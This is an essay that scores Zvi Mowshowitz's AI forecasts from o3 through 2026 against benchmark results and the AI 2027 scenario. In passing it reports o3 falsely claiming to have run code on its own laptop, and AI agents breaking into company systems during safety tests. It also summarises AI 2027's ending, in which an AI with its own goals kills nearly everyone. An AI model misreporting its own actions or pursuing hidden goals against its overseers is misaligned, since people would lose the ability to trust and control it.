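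Mowshowitz was "pretty sure" that o3 was not AGI, because he expected models trained this way to be best at mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers, and much less impressive elsewhere. But he found it plausible that o3 was AGI-level at coding. Coding mattered most to him because it feeds back into AI research, and he thought that if AI had reached that level in coding, general AGI was probably not far behind.

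The first claim held up, and hardly anyone now calls o3 AGI. Mowshowitz hedged the second with "plausible", but the evidence is against it. One LessWrong reader objected at the time that a model scoring 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified wasn't yet an AGI even in that narrow sense. METR later estimated o3's time horizon at under two hours, whereas professional programmers routinely handle projects that take weeks.

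o3 did not meet the condition for his third claim, so it doesn't test whether general AGI follows soon after AGI-level coding. The forecast is still open, since a later model may meet the condition. But if these models are good at coding because the answers are easy to check, their success is weaker evidence about work that is harder to check, which creates some tension in his argument.

One post that Mowshowitz quoted, with 6.4 million views, told software engineers to quit because their field would not exist in a year and a half. He replied that the work would change, and advised engineers to keep their jobs but move toward designing systems. The year and a half ended in mid-2026. AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, but software engineering still exists, so his reply was much more accurate than the post.

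### How long the next jump would take

OpenAI's researchers emphasized how quickly o3 had followed o1. Noam Brown said the gap was only three months and saw every reason to expect the same trajectory to continue. Mowshowitz thought the comparison was unfair because the three months ran from o1-preview's release, after safety testing, to o3's announcement, before safety testing. He put the true gap at 4–5 months, which he still called "scary fast".

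He then forecast that a similar jump to o4 would take substantially longer, unless o3 was good enough to speed up the research needed for it. He reasoned that part of o3's gain came from spending over $1,000 on a task, and that OpenAI could not multiply its spending that way many more times. He also thought the method was new, so researchers were still finding the easy improvements.

To score this forecast, we need to know the size of the jump and measure the time between models consistently. METR estimates that o1-preview had a 50% time horizon of roughly 20 minutes and o3 had one of about 110 minutes, an increase of about five times. A similar jump from o3 would mean a horizon of around nine hours. Measured from release to release, the gap between o1-preview and o3 was seven months, so even Mowshowitz's corrected gap was too short.

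| Candidate for the next jump | Time after o3's release | 50% time horizon | Verdict if it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Same day | Similar to o3's | Wrong |
| GPT-5 | Just under 4 months | Over 2 hours | Wrong |
| GPT-5.2 | Almost 8 months | About 6.5 hours | Partly right |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Almost 10 months | About 14 hours | Right |

o4-mini has the right name, but it was a small model, and GPT-5 was too modest an improvement on o3. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, is the best choice. It came from OpenAI, and its horizon falls within METR's usual factor-of-two error of the nine-hour mark. It also solved about 40% of FrontierMath, up from the released o3's 10%. Eight months is substantially longer than the 4–5 months Mowshowitz gave, but barely longer than the seven months that o3 really took. The forecast was therefore partly right. Claude Opus 4.6 passed nine hours more clearly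 in February 2026, but it came from a different company, and METR's range for it ran from 6 to 98 hours.

The verdict also depends on whether o3 sped up AI research. OpenAI reported that o3 could complete more than 40% of a sample of code changes written by its research engineers, but the company's safety advisers judged that o3 had not reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, although they mostly used Claude models. o3 probably helped OpenAI's researchers somewhat without changing their pace much, so the forecast counts.

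The exception made the forecast hard to refute. If a huge jump had arrived in three months, Mowshowitz could have said that o3 must have accelerated the research. He also raised the possibility, without knowing whether it was true, that OpenAI had trained o3 largely on data generated by o1. That would already be a form of AI improving AI, even if no model had done any research.

### FrontierMath and the other forecasters

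Mowshowitz found it "rather crazy" how many people had recently thought that 25% on FrontierMath was a year or more away. He hadn't published a number himself, but Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI had published a median forecast of 25% for the end of 2025, with an 80% chance that the score would fall between 14% and 60%. Besiroglu concluded that o3 had arrived about a year early.

Besiroglu's forecast looks better now than it did that December. In Epoch's tests, the released o3 scored only about 10%, and no public model reached about 25% until August 2025. By the end of 2025 the best score was around 40%, above his median but well within his range. Judged on publicly available models, he was a few months too cautious.

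The mathematician Terence Tao did worse. He had seen some of the hardest problems before o3 and thought they would "resist AIs for several years at least". The day after OpenAI's announcement, Epoch began recruiting mathematicians for an even harder set, Tier 4, in which small teams would spend six weeks on each problem. The best model solved about 5% of Tier 4 at its launch in July 2025. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no other model had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, less than two years after Tao's forecast.

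Mowshowitz joked that Tier 5 would have to consist of problems nobody knew how to solve, because "anything on a benchmark inevitably gets solved". He set no deadline, but he was right about Tier 4. In 2026 Epoch started a collection of unsolved problems.

### His view of o3 after its release

Mowshowitz was enthusiastic about o3 after using it in April 2025. In *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*, he called it only "modestly more intelligent" but much better at deciding when to search the web, run code or use another tool, and at combining these steps. He expected to use it for most of his own queries. He also complained that it made things up alarmingly often. Researchers at Transluce tested a version without a coding tool and found 71 conversations in which it claimed to have run code on its own laptop.

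Mowshowitz hadn't been coding himself, but he concluded from other people's reports that o3 was excellent at planning software and finding bugs, and that a different model should write the code. That is hard to reconcile with his suggestion in December 2024 that o3 might be AGI-level at coding.

The economist Tyler Cowen called o3 AGI. Mowshowitz disagreed in Cognitive Revolution's *Is o3 AGI?*, an interview recorded that month. By AGI he meant a system that could slot in anywhere and do all the cognitive work, and he said o3 was "obviously not" that. He thought Cowen was impressed because o3 excelled at what Cowen does all day, gathering and connecting large amounts of detail. Asked whether AI had begun to improve itself recursively, Mowshowitz answered "mostly no". But he also said o3 would have astonished him if he had seen it two years earlier, around the time he was writing about AutoGPT.

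Mowshowitz still believed that people were getting far less out of models than they could. When the host described a Google system that had reached a team of biologists' hypothesis before they published it, he suggested that the main obstacle to more such results was a "skill issue for the humans", who were bad at building scaffolding. o3 fits that view poorly, because the improvement he valued most came from OpenAI training the model itself to use tools.

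## AI 2027, GPT-5 and what followed, April 2025 to December 2026

AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story of how AI could far surpass people by the end of 2027. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher whose 2021 forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, had held up well. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has clumsy agents in 2025 and automates much of its coding in 2026. By March 2027 it has a superhuman coder, which does an AI researcher's coding work 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. OpenBrain sets copies of it to work on AI research, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) arrives by the end of the year, while China races to catch up. The story has two endings. In one, the company presses on despite signs that its AI has goals of its own, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down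 and people stay in charge.

Not all of AI 2027's co-authors expected progress as fast as the scenario's. Eli Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the overall timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030. Scott Alexander, another co-author, announced the scenario in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* under the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He thought there was only about a 20% chance of progress that fast.

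### The dates Mowshowitz gave

Mowshowitz reviewed the AI 2027 website before publication, played the authors' war game, and made the project his top choice when recommending grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In April he wrote a long commentary on the authors' podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He agreed with them on most points, and thought the scenario was conservative in places because its AIs copy human methods where they might well invent better ones. But he gave no year of his own for AGI.

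In June, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, he called 2027 "totally plausible" for a superhuman coder but said his median would be "substantially longer", again without naming a year. He accepted most of the scenario's logic. He agreed that AI was starting to speed up AI research and that the effect would grow sharply once people could hand over whole tasks without supervising them, but he guessed that this would take longer than the scenario predicted.

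So he gave no median to score. "Totally plausible" is also too vague to score, because it would still have been a reasonable statement if 2027 passed without a superhuman coder. If one arrives in 2027, that will count somewhat against his longer median.

### The argument over the timeline model

Mowshowitz wrote the June post in response to Titotal, a pseudonymous blogger and physicist who had published a long attack on the model behind the scenario's dates. The simpler of the model's two versions estimates when METR's time horizon at 80% success will be long enough for a superhuman coder. The estimate depends heavily on whether the horizon grows exponentially, with every doubling taking equally long, or superexponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the last. AI 2027 puts a large share of its probability on a superexponential curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time.

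Suppose the first doubling takes six months. The second then takes 5.4 months and the third 4.86, so three doublings take 16.26 months instead of 18. That is a small difference, but it compounds. If the first doubling takes D months, n doublings take

D + 0.9D + 0.81D + … = 10D(1 − 0.9ⁿ)

Getting from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a person a working year, about 2,000 hours, requires roughly 11 doublings. If the first doubling takes six months, all 11 take 66 months on the exponential curve and about 41 months on the curve where each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On the second curve, the total time for any number of doublings stays under 60 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after five years.

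The model also assumes that AI will speed up AI research, a second source of acceleration that confused Mowshowitz at first. This speedup applies to both curves, so even the "exponential" one eventually bends upward. The 10% rule is a separate claim that the length of tasks AI can do becomes easier to increase as the tasks get longer.

Titotal mainly complained that the forecasters had picked 10% without much justification, then treated both it and the starting horizon as certain. The model could give absurd results, such as a 5.8% chance of a superhuman coder in 2025 even if the best AI could only manage tasks lasting 15 nanoseconds. It also fitted the past badly. Run backward, it implied that algorithms were improving 66% faster than in 2022, while one of the forecasters put the true speedup at 3–30%. Because there were only 11 data points, Titotal could fit curves that matched the same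 history but predicted very different futures.

The second version of the model was supposed to start from the date when AI would max out RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks. The forecasters fitted a curve to the benchmark scores, but Titotal found that the code used their own estimates of the date instead.

Mowshowitz accepted much of Titotal's criticism. He agreed that essentially all the parameters should have been uncertain, that the model broke if it started from much shorter horizons, and that the mismatch over past research speed needed fixing. He also thought the later steps in the second version were mostly guesswork. But he considered it normal for forecasters to adjust a fitted curve by judgment, and he thought Titotal was holding a forecast about people and companies to the standards of physics. He argued that people have to make decisions about the future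 anyway, and that a rough model with stated probabilities is better than none.

He added that more uncertainty meant progress could also be faster than the model implied. One of his readers pointed out that the uncertainty wasn't symmetric, since a superhuman coder could arrive decades after mid-2027 but at most two years before it. Admitting more uncertainty should therefore have moved the average date later, even if the median stayed the same.

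Responding to the dispute over the curve, Lifland said that someone who ruled out the 10% effect entirely but accepted the rest of the model should find a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 significantly less likely, though still more than 10% likely. He also revised the model, which moved its estimates a year or two later.

METR had suggested that training models to act as agents might have caused the recent speedup, and that the boost might not last. Mowshowitz thought it "highly implausible" that such gains were nearly exhausted. He was right. Between o3 and Claude Opus 4.6, METR's time-horizon estimates doubled almost three times, taking a little over three months each time. The measurements can't separate the effect of agent training from that of other improvements, but they show no early plateau.

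His other defense was that time horizons get easier to extend as they lengthen. He argued that anyone who can sustain an effort for a year has solved most of the problems of sustaining it for ten, and that an AI that recovers from its errors need not fail as they accumulate. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research later found something close to this in software tasks where an AI can easily check its own work. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he estimated that the 50% horizon on such tasks was already between a month and several years, provided they needed few new ideas. The AI writes tests and keeps fixing its work until they pass. Greenblatt judged that growth in this horizon was well into the superexponential range. But he thought the horizon at 90% reliability was much shorter, and AIs still made poor judgments on work that was harder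 to check. Mowshowitz was only partly right, because he had made his claim about long tasks in general, not just those that are easy to check.

### His reading of GPT-5

When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Mowshowitz found it a clear practical improvement on o3, mainly because it hallucinated less often. He still preferred Anthropic's Claude Opus for conversation. Opus 4 had, in his words, put Anthropic "back in the game" that May. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, he concluded that GPT-5 was not a large gain in base capability and that OpenAI had invited disappointment by giving it that name. Most of the progress since GPT-4 had already reached the public through o1 and o3. GPT-5 was on trend in METR's measurements, although he suspected that fewer hallucinations might account for the whole improvement.

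He called the release strong evidence against very rapid scenarios and weak evidence for slower progress in general. Some made-up numbers show how both can be true. Say there is a 20% chance that we live in a very fast world, where GPT-5 has a 60% chance of being spectacular, while in any slower world it has a 5% chance. After an unspectacular GPT-5, the probability of the fast world is

(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 9.5%

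This halves the chance of the fast world but tells us almost nothing about whether AGI is more likely in 2032 or 2040.

Greenblatt made nearly the same update that month and quantified it in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. He had thought an eight-hour time horizon by August was possible, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours. He expected the horizon to double about every 170 days over the next two years.

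In *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, Mowshowitz complained that officials in Washington were going much further than either of them and deciding AGI was no longer a concern. He compared this to the panic in January, when DeepSeek released R1 and people wrongly concluded that China had caught up. He thought GPT-5's clumsy launch and overambitious name had now led people to make the opposite mistake about OpenAI.

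In August 2025, Mowshowitz wrote that it was "crazy" to claim to know AGI would not come soon, and defined "soon" as something like 2–10 years. He also said that progress might stall before then, perhaps indefinitely, but concluded that AGI was "still probably coming". The period from August 2027 to August 2035 is the nearest he came to a date range that year, though he was only defining "soon" and did not say how likely AGI was to arrive in that time. Nothing that has happened by December 2026 can settle whether he was right.

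### A bet he reviewed, and his expectations for 2026

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months and almost all of it within twelve. Mowshowitz expected a lot of progress but said he would bet against that. When he revisited the prediction in September, in *Yes AI continues to make rapid progress*, AI appeared to be writing about 40% of code and 20–25% of the code that went into production. He had been right about the six-month deadline, but he considered it an easy call and marked himself down overall. He also suspected that Amodei had misjudged the speed of adoption more than AI's capabilities. That was a fair reading, as AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs.

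Two releases that November impressed him much more than GPT-5 had. He called Google's Gemini 3 Pro "a vast intelligence with no spine" and thought it was the best model for several uses, though he disliked its behavior. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then became his favorite for conversation and coding. The policy writer Dean Ball called Opus 4.5 AGI. Mowshowitz disagreed in his *2025 year in review* but said he understood why Ball thought so. By then he was having Claude Code write software whenever something about a website annoyed him, though he doesn't consider himself a coder. Willison (2026) thought Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had crossed an "invisible capability line" and could suddenly solve much harder coding problems.

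In the same review, Mowshowitz predicted that agents would make big leaps in 2026, "and not only for coding". This was one of his few forecasts with a firm deadline, and it was right, as the next section shows. He also didn't expect "full High Weirdness" that year, though he wouldn't rule it out. That forecast is too vague to score. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, and daily life has mostly gone on as before. But AI agents also broke into real companies' systems during safety tests, which many people in 2025 would have called highly weird.

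### The evidence of 2026

If GPT-5 had been a sign of slower progress, the following year should have looked disappointing. Several measures improved sharply instead.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| METR 50% time horizon | Just over 2 hours (GPT-5, August 2025) | About 14 hours (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, best score | 154 (January 2026) | 174 (November 2026) |
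| Remote Labor Index, best score | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |
| Coding speedup estimated by Anthropic staff | 1.25 times (September 2025) | 4 times (April 2026) |

At Greenblatt's rate of one doubling every 170 days, the time horizon would have reached about five hours by February 2026. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 had a very wide range, but even the low end was six hours.

The best score on Epoch's combined index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, above the earlier trend. The best score had risen 20 points since January.

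The Remote Labor Index is closer to what Mowshowitz means by AGI. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 to measure how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. Anthropic published the 41.3% score when it released Fable 5.2. That is a large gain in 13 months, but the model still fell short on most of the projects. No model yet meets Mowshowitz's April 2025 standard for AGI, which was doing all the cognitive work.

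Progress was fastest in mathematics. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in September 2026, by proving that the equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also produced with AI, followed in November. Few people had expected anything like this so soon after GPT-5, but Mowshowitz had expected such models to excel in mathematics, among other fields.

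For timelines, the most important question is how much AI contributes to AI research. The Anthropic figures in the table come from surveys of employees, who probably overestimate the help they get, and Kokotajlo's own estimate of the coding speedup was only about two times. The evidence about research judgment is more direct. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 5.5 choose experiments on eight AI research tasks while a fixed coding agent ran them. It was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 experts. Earlier that year, Greenblatt had thought AI was probably several years from matching top experts at this. AI is still poor at some other research judgments, though. In a November test of picking the better of two AI safety proposals, two of the newest models scored near chance and another scored below it.

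AI also remains weak at messy work outside research. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes attempts to measure this weakness by having AI run simulated vending machines, live events, and a real cafe and shop. Its presenter, Rob Wiblin, considers the gap between AI's performance on clean and messy tasks one of the biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

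### Whether he was right to cut the fastest scenarios

Mowshowitz lowered his probability of "very rapid" scenarios but never said which years he meant. If he meant AGI by the end of 2026, he was right, barring a surprise in the last few weeks. If he meant scenarios at roughly the pace of AI 2027, with AI taking over AI research in 2027 or 2028, it is too early to judge, but the cut now looks premature.

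By spring 2026, Greenblatt put the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, almost double his estimate after GPT-5 and slightly higher than his estimate before it. Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's latest coding model had beaten his expectations, and then Opus 4.6 did so again. He had also expected time horizons on easily checked software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but they were around twenty times as long.

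The August update was still defensible. A spectacular GPT-5 would have been a reason to expect AGI sooner, so an ordinary one had to be at least a slight reason to expect it later. Mowshowitz also warned at the time that many people were overreacting. His weaker claim, that future progress was likely to be somewhat slower, has held up less well than his claim about the extremes, since METR's time horizons grew faster after GPT-5 than before it.

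The AI 2027 forecasters followed the same pattern, but lengthened their timelines more before shortening them. They now forecast an "automated coder", a slightly weaker milestone than the superhuman coder, reached when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published on December 31, put full coding automation about 3–5 years later than their original model had. Three months later, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

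In its latest grading, published in August 2026, the AI Futures Project found that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. Because progress accelerates in the scenario, real progress would also have to accelerate to keep up even 75% of its pace. The group also marked some clear misses. China had not merged its AI companies' work into a national project, and the leading American labs were less secure than the fictional OpenBrain.

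Kokotajlo took the scenario's pace as another reason to expect automated coding slightly sooner. Lifland set his forecast later than the model's to allow for mistakes in the model, as he had in 2025. According to a reader's comment under the August update, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive work is November 2028, with a 23% chance by the end of 2027. Both dates fall early in the period that Mowshowitz had called "soon".
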